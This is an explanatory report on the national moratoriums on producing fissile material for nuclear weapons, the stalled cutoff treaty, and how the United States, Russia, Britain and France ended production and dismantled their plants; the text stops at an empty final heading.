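# Declared halts on producing fissile material and the stalled cutoff treaty

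## Fissile material, who holds it, and what a production halt would stop

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain the weapon's chain reaction. In practice this means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have each stated publicly that they no longer produce either for weapons. No treaty binds them to these declared halts, or moratoriums, and no common inspection system checks them. The proposed Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty, or cutoff treaty, would ban this production for every state that joined. The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that decides by consensus, has been responsible for the treaty since the 1990s but has never negotiated its text.

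### How states make it

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), which can. Enrichment plants raise the share of U-235, today nearly always by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium with up to 5% U-235, while weapons usually need more than 90%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) begins at 20%, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, regards uranium at or above that level as directly usable in a weapon. That threshold is a convention, and an appendix by four specialists to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, cites studies in which uranium enriched to little more than 10% could make a practical weapon.

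Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. It stays in the highly radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and extracts it chemically, after which it is called separated plutonium. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90% of the isotope plutonium-239. Plutonium from the spent fuel of power reactors contains only 50–60%, but it is usable even in a first-generation weapon design, so civilian plutonium cannot simply be left out of the count.

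Controls usually focus on production because it is the hard part. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms control experts founded in 2006, calls it the most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon, in a text reprinted by WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. The plants are also few. According to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, fourteen countries operate enrichment plants, and five (France, Russia, Japan, India and China) operate civilian plants that separate plutonium from power reactor fuel. Some production plants are large enough to be hard to overlook. The main plutonium extraction building at Hanford, in the US state of Washington, is more than 300 metres long.

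Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make HEU, and a reprocessing plant produces plutonium whatever its owner intends to do with it. A ban on production for weapons therefore leaves most of this equipment in lawful use, and someone has to check what it produces and where the material goes.

### What a state can limit

A state can limit its production of new fissile material, its stocks of material made in earlier years, or how it uses its material, for example by promising that some of it will never go into a weapon. These limits are independent, and a production halt imposes only the first. France has stopped producing, but it has explicitly stated that it will, as necessary, build new weapons from material freed by its 1990s reductions, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026).

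A state that halts production of fissile material for weapons can keep producing the same material for other uses without breaking its pledge. The Soviet Union stopped making HEU for weapons in 1988 but kept making it for civilian and non-weapons military uses, and Russia still does. In September 2025, the US Department of Energy awarded a contract for a pilot enrichment plant whose planned products include HEU for naval reactors.

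The choice of limits also explains why the proposed treaty has more than one name. Governments that want to ban only new production tend to call it a fissile material cutoff treaty. Those that also want it to cover existing stocks often drop the word "cutoff", as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, explains in *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*.

A government that declares a halt decides for itself what the halt covers, can withdraw the declaration without anyone's consent, and owes no other state access to its plants. Any of these treaties would define the banned production in a single text and legally oblige each party to the others to observe the ban. Most proposals would also require inspections, but the draft that the United States put forward in 2006 had no verification procedures because the George W. Bush administration believed that nobody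 could effectively verify such a ban.

A cutoff treaty would change little for most countries. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons have already agreed not to make fissile material for them, and they accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The new obligations would fall mainly on nine states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are outside the treaty. NTI concludes that a cutoff would have little value unless all or most of the nine took part.

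### The stocks at the beginning of 2025

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimates that the world has about 1,810 tonnes of fissile material, made up of 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them.

| State | HEU, total | HEU in or available for weapons | Plutonium, total | Plutonium in or available for weapons |
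|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 672 | 193 | 88 |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| France | 29 | 25 | 105 | 6 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 | 14 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| India | 6 | none | 12 | 0.73 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| North Korea | uncertain | uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| States without nuclear weapons | about 4 | none | about 47 | none |
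| **World (rounded)** | **1,240** | **1,100** | **570** | **140** |

*Tonnes of unirradiated material. Figures for the nuclear-armed states come from the IPFM tables in Kristensen and Korda; the world totals and the figures for states without nuclear weapons come from IPFM.*

Russia and the United States hold nine-tenths of the 140 tonnes of plutonium and an even larger share of the weapons HEU. The IAEA counts HEU in units of 25 kg of U-235, which it treats as roughly the amount one weapon requires. The HEU in or available for weapons comes to about 40,000 of these units, while the world had about 12,200 warheads in January 2026. If all nine states stopped production, Russia and the United States would still have ample material for more warheads.

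Only the American and British figures for weapons material are based on official data. The others are estimates from outside government. The estimate for Russia's weapons HEU has an uncertainty of 120 tonnes either way, which is more than Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan hold combined. A 2014 analysis found reason to think France has perhaps 6 to 10 tonnes of weapon-grade HEU, compared with 25 in the table.

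The category "not available for weapons" also depends partly on promises. IPFM places material there if it originated outside a weapons programme, or if an agreement or a state's own declaration rules out its use in weapons. Most of the 49.4 tonnes of American plutonium in this category is still in the form of weapon components. Russia pledged not to use 25 tonnes of its share for military purposes, but an October 2025 law may have cancelled that pledge.

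### Who has stopped and who has not

The four states with a declared halt ended production of HEU for weapons in different years: Britain in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1988, the United States in 1992 and France in 1996. For plutonium, the dates are 1988 for the United States, 1992 for France, 1995 for Britain and April 2010 for Russia, when it shut down its last production reactor.

China has never declared a halt, although the tables in Kristensen and Korda list its military production of HEU as stopped in 1987 and that of plutonium in 1991. It has also become less open. Its last report to the IAEA on civilian plutonium declared 40.9 kg as of the end of 2016. Since then it has apparently finished two reprocessing plants near Jinta, in Gansu province, and seems to have begun a third. The tables list the purpose of the two finished plants, civilian or military, as uncertain.

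For the remaining four states IPFM chooses its words with some care, since the evidence differs from one to the next:

- India is producing plutonium for weapons, and HEU for naval propulsion.
- Pakistan produces both plutonium and HEU for weapons.
- Israel, on the prevailing belief, produces plutonium. It has confirmed nothing.
- North Korea has the capability to produce weapon-grade plutonium and HEU.

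The wording on North Korea is cautious. The tables in Kristensen and Korda list its military plutonium production as continuing and only its HEU production as uncertain, and in June 2026 the IPFM reported a new enrichment facility there. All four countries' stocks are small compared with those of Russia and the United States. Pakistan's weapons plutonium totals about 0.6 tonnes, less than a hundredth of Russia's. But these are the stocks that are still growing, and a production ban would affect them first.

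### How much of it is under inspection

Inspectors have access to only a little under a tenth of the world's fissile material, and none of the material they can inspect is in weapons or available for them. They have access to about 8 of the 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, made up of the holdings of states without nuclear weapons and 3.8 tonnes that France has declared civilian. They have access to a larger share of the plutonium, about 165 of 570 tonnes. This includes 99 tonnes of French civilian plutonium under the safeguards of Euratom, the European nuclear authority, and 47 tonnes owned by states without nuclear weapons.

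The figure of 165 tonnes probably overstates how much material is monitored. It includes about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that a 1997 agreement opens to American monitors, and IPFM thinks it unlikely that the United States is carrying out inspections at present. Coverage can also shrink for reasons unrelated to weapons policy. Britain's half-tonne of civilian HEU, for example, left Euratom safeguards when the country left the European Union. In May 2025 the IAEA was still reporting Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which was then 409 kg. By March 2026, after Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the material was no longer under safeguards.

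### Where the idea of a cutoff came from

Proposals to control production are nearly as old as the bomb. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946, would have given an international authority ownership or management of all dangerous atomic activity, but it failed because of Cold War suspicion. President Eisenhower made a narrower offer in his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U. S. S. R* (1956). Once an inspection system was working satisfactorily, the United States would be ready to arrange that future production anywhere in the world no longer added to weapons stockpiles. He said both countries would keep their existing weapons during the early phases.

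That last condition mattered a great deal because the United States was far ahead. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified American documents, shows that officials discussed this advantage frankly. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1960, Secretary of State Christian Herter argued that a cutoff would preserve a ten-to-one lead over Moscow and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that air defence and anti-missile weapons needed more material. Eisenhower overruled them, partly because inspections would let Americans see inside the Soviet Union. A year later the Joint Chiefs themselves calculated that a freeze in mid-1963 would leave the United States with three times as much material as the Soviet Union, and found the idea "not disadvantageous".

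Soviet officials could make the same calculation. When President Lyndon Johnson renewed the proposal in 1964, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin asked why his government should accept it when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. The United States offered to transfer more material to peaceful uses than it asked the Soviet Union to give up, without result. American enthusiasm waned as the Soviet stock grew. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the shrinking ratio between the two stocks had made a cutoff less advantageous, "if advantageous at all". In March 1969 President Nixon decided to "let it rest there". Burr also stresses that these offers had propaganda value for both sides, so some may not have been serious attempts at agreement. Still, it is clear enough that Washington favoured a cutoff most when its lead was largest, and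 that Moscow refused one while it was behind.

Other governments continued to promote the proposal. In 1978 the Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau included a cutoff in the "strategy of suffocation" that he put to a special session of the UN General Assembly. The superpowers were largely indifferent to the strategy, according to Meyer (2016), but the session's final document called for an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. Serious interest returned when the Cold War ended. The United States announced in July 1992 that it would no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and in September 1993 President Clinton called at the United Nations for a multilateral ban.

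On 16 December 1993 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 48/75 L, *Prohibition of the production of fissile materials for nuclear weapons*, by consensus. The resolution recommends negotiating a treaty that is "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable". It does not specify the forum for negotiations, requests the IAEA's help in examining how to verify a ban, and contains no provision on material that states had already produced.

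## How the United States and Russia ended weapons production

The United States stopped making HEU for weapons in 1964 and plutonium in 1988, but it did not declare a halt until July 1992. Russia stopped putting new plutonium into weapons in 1994, but three of its reactors kept producing plutonium until 2008–2010 because they also heated two Siberian cities. Under a 1997 agreement, both countries must keep their closed plutonium reactors shut down, and each may check the other's. Neither has accepted a similar obligation on HEU production.

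### American uranium

US plants made 1,045 tonnes of HEU between 1945 and 1992, according to the US Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001). About 70% of it was made from 1956 to 1964, when large plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Portsmouth, Ohio, were both making HEU. Output peaked in 1959 at 102 tonnes, about seven times China's current HEU stockpile.

The United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964, under President Lyndon Johnson. The department says the plants had met defence needs by then. Oak Ridge shut down the two buildings that did the final stages of enrichment, and for the next two decades its other buildings made only low-enriched uranium, at up to about 5% U-235.

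Portsmouth also stopped making HEU for weapons in 1964, but kept making it for naval, space and research reactors for another 28 years. The department's annual figures add up to about 806 tonnes through 1964 and 240 tonnes afterwards. Nearly a quarter of all American HEU was therefore made after production for weapons ended.

About three-quarters of this later material contained more than 96% U-235, while the HEU used in weapons averaged about 93%. Measuring Portsmouth's product would not have shown that the plant had stopped producing HEU for the weapons programme.

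In November 1991 the department announced that it would suspend HEU production at Portsmouth, and it later made the decision permanent. The plant produced its last 1.4 tonnes in 1992. By February 1993 workers had removed the remaining HEU gas from the equipment, and Portsmouth turned to making fuel for commercial power reactors. The American end date for HEU is often given as 1992 because the United States stopped making it for any purpose that year. American nuclear-powered warships still run on HEU, and some of their fuel now comes from material originally made for weapons, as IPFM notes.

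The department's first total was too low. In June 1994 it told the press that the country had produced 994 tonnes of HEU, 51 tonnes less than its later figure. The difference is about as much HEU as France and Britain together hold today. Staff had relied on incomplete reports and had not had time to check them against the plants' operating records. Part of the gap came from a narrower definition, which left out some early uranium enriched to less than 90%. The department found the errors only when it drew up a full balance of everything it had produced, received, used and kept.

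### American plutonium

The department's companion history, *Plutonium* (1996), covers 1944 to 1994. Its chapter *Plutonium Acquisitions* gives start-up and shutdown dates for all 14 US production reactors, nine at Hanford in Washington state and five at Savannah River in South Carolina. Together they made 103.4 tonnes of plutonium, about two-thirds of it at Hanford.

Cutbacks in plutonium production began in the same year as those in HEU. One reactor at Savannah River closed in June 1964, then three at Hanford closed by June 1965. Five more Hanford reactors closed between 1967 and January 1971, leaving one in service at Hanford and four at Savannah River.

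In the early 1980s the US government tried to get more weapon-grade plutonium out of the reactors it still had. Weapon-grade plutonium contains less than 7% of the isotope plutonium-240, and the usual Savannah River product contained about 6%. From 1981 the operators removed material from three of the reactors sooner, which cut the share to 3%. They could then mix this purer plutonium with lower-grade stock and stay under the 7% limit. The government upgraded about 2.8 tonnes this way between 1982 and 1990. At Hanford, workers measured spent fuel piece by piece to find the parts that had absorbed fewer neutrons, which yielded another 425 kg of weapon-grade plutonium.

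Blending continued for two years after the United States last produced plutonium. It increased the weapon-grade stock without creating new plutonium, so a pledge covering only production would not obviously rule it out.

The remaining reactors closed within a few years of one another:

- one at Savannah River in June 1985
- Hanford's N-Reactor in January 1987
- two at Savannah River in June and August 1988

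The fifth, K-Reactor at Savannah River, went on standby in July 1992. The department was still maintaining it in the mid-1990s in case it needed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of warheads. But Savannah River's plutonium total ends in 1988, so that year is a reasonable date for the end of American plutonium production.

### The statement of 13 July 1992

On 13 July 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced measures against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including a decision "not to produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear explosive purposes" (Bush 1992, *Statement on Nuclear Nonproliferation Efforts*). An accompanying White House fact sheet used firmer wording, that the United States "shall not produce" these materials for that use.

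Legally, the American pledge was a statement of presidential policy with no end date or conditions, and a later president could withdraw it with another statement. The American representative in Geneva had the text registered as an official document of the Conference on Disarmament (Ledogar 1992, *Letter dated 20 July 1992 from the Representative of the United States*). This put the pledge before every member of the Conference but created no obligation to any of them.

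According to the fact sheet, the White House made the decision in the hope that governments in tense regions, including the Middle East and South Asia, would do the same. The decision had little to do with American stocks or production, because the United States had already stopped producing material for weapons. An official who briefed reporters that day acknowledged this fairly openly, explaining that the country had made no plutonium since 1988 as a "practice" and that the announcement turned this into "a strong American commitment" (Scherr, 1992, *Bush Announces Comprehensive Nonproliferation Plan*).

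The official added that the United States had not produced HEU for many years either. That was true only of HEU for weapons. Portsmouth had made 9.1 tonnes in 1989 and 6.2 tonnes in 1990 for other purposes, and the United States also produced HEU in 1992. The pledge came 28 years after the United States stopped producing HEU for weapons, four years after it stopped producing plutonium, and eight months after it decided to suspend all HEU production.

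The pledge left out three things that matter to a weapons programme or lie close to one:

- **Naval fuel.** The words "for nuclear explosive purposes" allow HEU production for ships and submarines, including at the pilot enrichment plant now planned.
- **Tritium.** It is neither plutonium nor uranium, so the government could keep K-Reactor ready to make it.
- **Stocks.** Bush promised nothing about material that already existed. In September 1994 the government still held 85 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, according to the US Department of Energy's *DOE Facilities*, another part of the plutonium history, although it had declared 38.2 tonnes of this surplus by the time the history appeared.

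### Russia's reactors and the cities they heated

American records allow US HEU production to be traced year by year, but without official figures, nobody outside the Russian government can do the same for Soviet production up to the 1988 halt. The record on plutonium is better, mainly because the United States spent nearly two decades negotiating and paying for the end of Russian plutonium production.

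Russia had 13 plutonium production reactors in three cities closed to outsiders: five at Ozersk in the Urals, and five at Seversk and three at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia. Two of the Zheleznogorsk reactors produced only plutonium and shut down in 1992, according to Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor*. By 1994 only ADE-4 and ADE-5 at Seversk and ADE-2 at Zheleznogorsk were still running. They supplied most of the heat and electricity for the surrounding cities.

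The reactors were originally meant to produce plutonium, with heat and power as by-products. From 1993 they ran for the heat and power instead, according to a US government press release in LLNL's *Only two Russian plutonium production reactors remaining* (2008). They still made weapon-grade plutonium, at a rate that American officials put at up to 1.5 tonnes a year. Russia stored this plutonium as oxide and, from 1994, kept it out of its weapons programme.

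The two governments first agreed to close the reactors in March 1994. The Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that eight years earlier he could not have imagined such a step in his "most fantastic dreams", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Agrees to Close Reactors, End Production of Plutonium*. In June, Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed the formal text, *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America*. All the listed reactors were to close permanently by 2000, and any plutonium they produced after the agreement took effect was to stay out of weapons. The list included all 13 Russian reactors and 13 of the 14 American ones, leaving out K-Reactor, which the United States was keeping for tritium.

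This agreement never took effect. Russia would not let it enter into force until the cities had another source of energy. A joint study in 1995 concluded that the cheapest and quickest solution was to convert the reactors' cores, so that the reactors would keep producing heat without making weapon-grade plutonium. In September 1997 the two sides adopted that plan, with a deadline of 31 December 2000. They expected it to cost about $150 million, which they would share.

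The plan also failed. The reactors were still making weapon-grade plutonium in March 2003, when the two governments agreed to close them and build fossil-fuel plants in their place. The reactors were to keep running until the new plants were ready. They had about 15 years of life left and could have produced another 25 tonnes over that time, enough for roughly one weapon a day, according to a US Energy Department announcement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. American staff also needed permission to enter the closed cities before work could begin, and the two governments signed agreements on access in July 2003.

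ADE-4 closed on 20 April 2008 and ADE-5 on 5 June, as recorded in IPFM's *Russia ends plutonium production in Seversk* (2008). ADE-2 closed on 15 April 2010, according to IPFM's *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010). Interfax put the American contribution to the replacement plants at $728 million, nearly five times the estimated cost of the whole conversion project.

Even then, Russia still had to separate plutonium from ADE-2's fuel. The reprocessing plant at Zheleznogorsk began work on the last batch on 6 March 2012, according to IPFM's *Russia to complete separation of weapon-grade plutonium* (2012). The end of Russian production can therefore be dated to 1994, when new plutonium stopped going into weapons, to 2010, when the last reactor closed, or to 2012, when the last separation of weapon-grade plutonium began.

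The last reactor closed sixteen years after the first agreement because the cities had no other source of heat. The delay was not due to a military need for plutonium, since Russia had already stopped using the reactors' output in weapons and both countries had surplus plutonium from dismantled warheads.

### The 1997 agreement

The plan to convert the reactors was part of a wider US–Russian agreement on plutonium production reactors. Gore and Chernomyrdin signed it in Moscow on 23 September 1997, and it took effect immediately. White House documents in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997) describe the agreement as the first limit the two countries had placed on warhead materials. Earlier treaties had limited only missiles, bombers and other delivery vehicles.

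The agreement has three main obligations:

1. Neither country may restart a plutonium production reactor that it has shut down. In 1997 this covered ten Russian reactors and, by the White House's count, all 14 American ones.
2. Russia had to convert its three operating reactors by the end of 2000 and close them at the end of their normal lives.
3. Russia may not use in weapons any plutonium that the three reactors produced between the signing and their conversion.

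Each obligation had its own verification method. American and Russian monitors could install seals or other equipment at each other's closed reactors and return periodically to inspect them, so that neither side could restart a reactor unnoticed. A detailed annex set out the procedures, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign Agreements On Plutonium-Production Reactors*.

For the converted reactors, American monitors were to measure random samples of fresh fuel and place devices where spent fuel left the reactor. The type of fuel and its time in the reactor determine the grade of plutonium produced, so if Russia used the agreed fuel and removed it on schedule, the plutonium could not be weapon-grade. The conversions did not go ahead, so this monitoring never took place.

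The checks on stored plutonium mattered more. Russia stores the plutonium in tagged and sealed containers, which American monitors may inspect periodically. The monitors may also measure the contents of randomly chosen containers to confirm that the plutonium is weapon-grade and newly produced. Without these measurements, Russia could fill the containers with plutonium from power reactors and keep the weapon-grade plutonium for weapons.

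According to the *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement* from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warhead stockpile, the NNSA and a Defense Department agency were responsible for monitoring on the American side. A joint US–Russian commission oversaw the agreement and dealt with disputes. The International Atomic Energy Agency had no role, so other governments had to rely on what Washington and Moscow told them.

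The stock of monitored plutonium grew well beyond the 4.5 to 9 tonnes that the negotiators estimated in 1997. The upper figure matches six years of production at 1.5 tonnes a year, from the start of 1995 to the conversion deadline at the end of 2000. The reactors then ran for another seven to nine years, and IPFM now puts the amount under the agreement at about 15 tonnes.

IPFM's *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors* (2008) gives another figure, 18 tonnes, for all the plutonium the three reactors produced from 1994, with 10 tonnes stored at Seversk and 8 at Zheleznogorsk. The starting dates probably account for the difference, because the monitoring applies only to plutonium that Russia separated in 1997 or later.

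The agreement was apparently still in force as of 1 January 2025, but IPFM considers it unlikely that the United States is carrying out inspections. Russia would then still be legally required to keep the 15 tonnes out of weapons, but the United States would have no recent measurements to show that Russia is complying.

The agreement was also narrow from the beginning. It leaves out HEU, and it does not restrict weapons plutonium that Russia separated before 1997, which makes up most of Russia's stock. The White House summary of its provisions lists no ban on building new production reactors. The agreement does contain a binding promise about particular reactors and one particular stock, along with written inspection rights, none of which the 1992 statement has.

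| State and material | Last production | Declaration | Binding or monitored commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, HEU | 1964 for weapons; 1992 for all uses | Bush's statement, July 1992 | None on production |
| United States, plutonium | 1988 | Bush's statement, July 1992 | 1997 agreement: closed reactors must stay closed, and Russia may check |
| Russia, HEU | 1988 for weapons; continues for other uses | Public statement that production for weapons has ended | None on production |
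| Russia, plutonium | 1994 for weapons; last reactor closed in 2010; last separation began in 2012 | Commitment in 1994 to keep new plutonium out of weapons | 1997 agreement: closed reactors must stay closed and about 15 tonnes must stay out of weapons; the United States may check both but probably no longer does |

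## How Britain and France ended production, and what France dismantled

Britain announced its halt in April 1995. It had last made HEU for weapons 33 years earlier, and deliveries of plutonium to its warhead factory were just ending. France announced its halt in 1996 and then began dismantling its plants. Britain has published the size of its military stock and has been able to get material from the United States. France has shown foreign visitors what is left of its plants but has not published how much military material they produced.

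### The British announcement

The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, announced the British halt in New York on 18 April 1995, at the conference on whether to extend the NPT. Many states without nuclear weapons thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. In his speech, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review*, Hurd (1995) listed Britain's reductions and called for an early start to negotiations on a cutoff. To remove doubts about Britain's commitment, he added that the country "has ceased the production of fissile material for explosive purposes".

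Strictly speaking, Hurd was reporting a fact and made no promise about the future. The Independent nevertheless called his statement a formal commitment to end production, and noted that only Russia and the United States had made one before. Like the American pledge of 1992, his wording left Britain free to produce HEU for submarines.

Hurd gave no dates. When a member of Parliament asked two weeks later when production had stopped, the minister David Davis replied that it was "not our practice to disclose details of past production", according to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. The defence secretary, George Robertson, later said that Britain had made no HEU for defence purposes since 1962, according to Hansard's *highly enriched uranium production*.

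The best public evidence on plutonium is a set of delivery records in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, published in 2000. Sellafield, in north-west England, extracted plutonium from reactor fuel and sent it to Aldermaston, where staff made it into warhead components. Between April 1989 and March 1995, Sellafield delivered 171 to 271 kg a year. Deliveries fell to 21 kg the following year and to less than 0.1 kg in each of the next three.

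The deliveries in those six years totalled about 1.25 tonnes, compared with a weapons stock of 3.5 tonnes in 1999. Sellafield may have extracted some of this plutonium earlier, so the records do not show exactly when production ended. But they suggest that Britain, unlike the United States in 1992, gave up a supply it had been using until very recently.

### What Britain could get from the United States

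A 1958 defence agreement allows Britain and the United States to transfer nuclear material to each other. Between 1960 and 1979, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of HEU and 6.7 kg of tritium in return, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. The HEU equalled about a third of the military stock Britain declared in 1998.

The trade also helped the American weapons programme. In 1964 the United States promised not to use plutonium from British civil reactors in weapons. But the plutonium in the final exchange, 0.8 tonnes in 1975–1979, came entirely from military reactors, and some of it went into American warheads.

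In Hansard (2001), the government said there had been no formal exchanges of plutonium for HEU since 1980. Cooperation with the United States on enrichment continued. According to Hansard (1982), the defence secretary, John Nott, dropped a plan to make some of Britain's HEU at Capenhurst, in north-west England, and buy the rest from the United States. Instead, a new plant at Capenhurst would enrich natural uranium to an intermediate level and the Americans would finish the enrichment, which Nott said was more economic. According to Hansard (1985), Capenhurst was producing the intermediate material by late that year, and the government expected it to meet all foreseeable defence needs for HEU once the Americans had enriched it further.

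Robertson's date of 1962 is consistent with this because the last step took place in another country. But Britain was still enriching uranium for defence in the 1980s, which the date alone would not suggest.

Halting production is much easier for a state that an ally can supply. A state that depends on its own plants must decide, before closing them, whether its stock will last for the decades it expects to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. If the stock runs short, it has to rebuild the plants. Britain could turn to the United States instead, and Hurd's statement covered only British production, so it did not rule out acquiring more material from the Americans.

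The halt left Britain dependent on American policy and plants. Because the United States stopped making HEU for any purpose in 1992, any further supply would have had to come from existing American stocks or new American production. Other governments also learn less from Britain's halt than from one by a state with no supplier, because Britain was risking less.

### The stock declaration of 1998

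The UK Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Defence Review*, published in July 1998, listed Britain's military stocks as 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, 21.9 tonnes of HEU and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium. According to the Arms Control Association, Britain was the first nuclear-weapon state to disclose its total defence stocks. A minister explained in Hansard that the totals include material inside warheads and submarine reactors, but he declined to give more detail on where the rest was. The government also kept the isotopic make-up of the plutonium secret.

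The review cut operationally available warheads to fewer than 200 and declared some plutonium surplus. During July and August, Britain placed about 4.1 tonnes of plutonium at Sellafield under safeguards, according to Hansard (2000). Britain also promised to add 0.3 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium from Aldermaston. Subtracting both amounts from 7.6 tonnes leaves 3.2 tonnes, the same as IPFM's current figure for British plutonium in or available for weapons.

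Only 0.3 tonnes of this total came from the plutonium Britain had set aside for warheads. The plutonium at Sellafield was reactor-grade, and the ministry says it never needed this material for weapons. The ministry had kept inspectors away from it because outsiders who knew the quantity could have better estimated how much weapon-grade plutonium the same reactors had produced. Britain declared no surplus HEU.

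Britain also said in the review that it would stop using its right, as a nuclear-weapon state, to take material out of safeguards for use in weapons. Britain's civilian plutonium now exceeds 100 tonnes, so this promise covers far more material than the 0.3 tonnes and may matter more, though it is still only a national declaration.

The plutonium history published two years later did not quite balance. According to the records, Aldermaston had acquired 16.83 tonnes and disposed of 13.61 tonnes, which should have left 3.22 tonnes. Staff counted 3.51 tonnes, a surplus of 0.29 tonnes, which is about seven times North Korea's estimated stock of separated plutonium. The ministry blamed poor records from the 1950s and early 1960s, which is plausible, and a surplus is no sign that anyone diverted material.

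### Chirac's decision

In January 1996 France carried out its last nuclear test, in the South Pacific. In February, President Jacques Chirac's government announced a halt to fissile material production and a plan to dismantle the plants, according to *Nuclear weapons can be eliminated* by Kanazaki (2009), a reporter for the Japanese newspaper Chugoku Shimbun. France had already stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1992. The new steps were to stop producing HEU as well and to make both halts hard to reverse.

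The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which owned the enrichment plant, gives the official reasoning in a display panel on the nuclear test ban. It describes irreversible dismantling as consistent with "strict sufficiency", the doctrine that France should have no more nuclear weapons than deterrence requires (CEA, 2026).

### Taking Pierrelatte apart

Pierrelatte, in southern France, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, a method older than the centrifuge. Compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers, and molecules with U-235 pass through a little more easily because they are slightly lighter. Each stage enriches the gas only slightly, so hundreds or thousands are needed. Pierrelatte had 2,096 stages in four units, for low, medium, high and very high enrichment.

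The fullest account is *D&D of the French High Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2003), by Behar, Guiberteau and colleagues, engineers at CEA and the company that ran the plant. Construction began in 1960 and HEU production in 1967. The low- and medium-enrichment units closed in November 1982, while the two high-enrichment units ran until June 1996. After 1982, those two must have processed uranium that arrived already partly enriched.

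The dismantling had four main steps:

1. Workers pumped the remaining gas out of all four units. In the two high-enrichment units they also used a chemical rinse to turn solid uranium deposits back into gas. This recovered more uranium and reduced the risk of an accidental chain reaction during later work.
2. They removed compressors, pipes and valves, cut up the larger pieces and sent them for decontamination.
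3. The diffusers, which are the vessels that hold the barriers, went to a purpose-built workshop. Staff measured the U-235 in each one, took out the barriers and crushed them.
4. They blended crushed barriers from all four units so that each 220-litre drum held no more than about 20 g of U-235, then set the mixture in concrete.

The dismantling involved 4,000 diffusers, 1,330 tonnes of barriers and 1,200 km of pipes, according to France's *Dismantling of plants for the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2010), a paper for that year's NPT review conference. About 250 people were working on it in 2003. The managers originally planned to finish at the end of 2007, but in April 2010 France expected to finish later that year. Kanazaki put the cost at €600 million.

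The plan left the four buildings standing. They were structurally sound but did not meet all the newer earthquake standards, which limited their industrial use. Some staff moved to Eurodif, a large civilian enrichment plant on the same site, so France kept their skills.

### Marcoule, where the work will take decades

France produced plutonium at Marcoule. Its 2010 paper lists three reactors there, G1, G2 and G3, which ran between 1956 and 1984, and the UP1 reprocessing plant, which opened in 1958. UP1 stopped separating plutonium for weapons in 1992 but kept operating until the end of 1997. It also handled spent fuel from commercial reactors, and reprocessed about 18,600 tonnes of fuel over its lifetime, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

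UP1 is much harder to dismantle than Pierrelatte because parts of it are highly radioactive, so workers have to remove them with remotely operated equipment. Kanazaki gave an estimated cost of €5.6 billion and a completion date of 2040, while France's paper gave 2035.

By 2009, workers had removed the reactors' cooling equipment and heat exchangers and sent 4,000 tonnes of scrap metal to a waste site. The cores, which contain highly radioactive graphite, remained. A change in the law meant that France had to create a new place to put the graphite before removing it. France scheduled this second phase for 2020–2035, and Kanazaki put the cost of dismantling all three reactors at €500 million.

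Kanazaki's figures for the two sites add up to €6.7 billion. France's total was €6 billion, of which it had spent €2 billion by April 2010.

The same French paper opens by claiming that France is the only state to have "closed and dismantled" all its plants for making weapons material. France had closed them all, but by its own timetable the dismantling would take another 25 years. The reactors the paper lists, G1, G2 and G3, had all stopped by 1984, eight years before France says it ended plutonium production for weapons. The paper does not explain where the plutonium from those years came from, though UP1 could have been processing older fuel.

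### Why dismantling is stronger evidence

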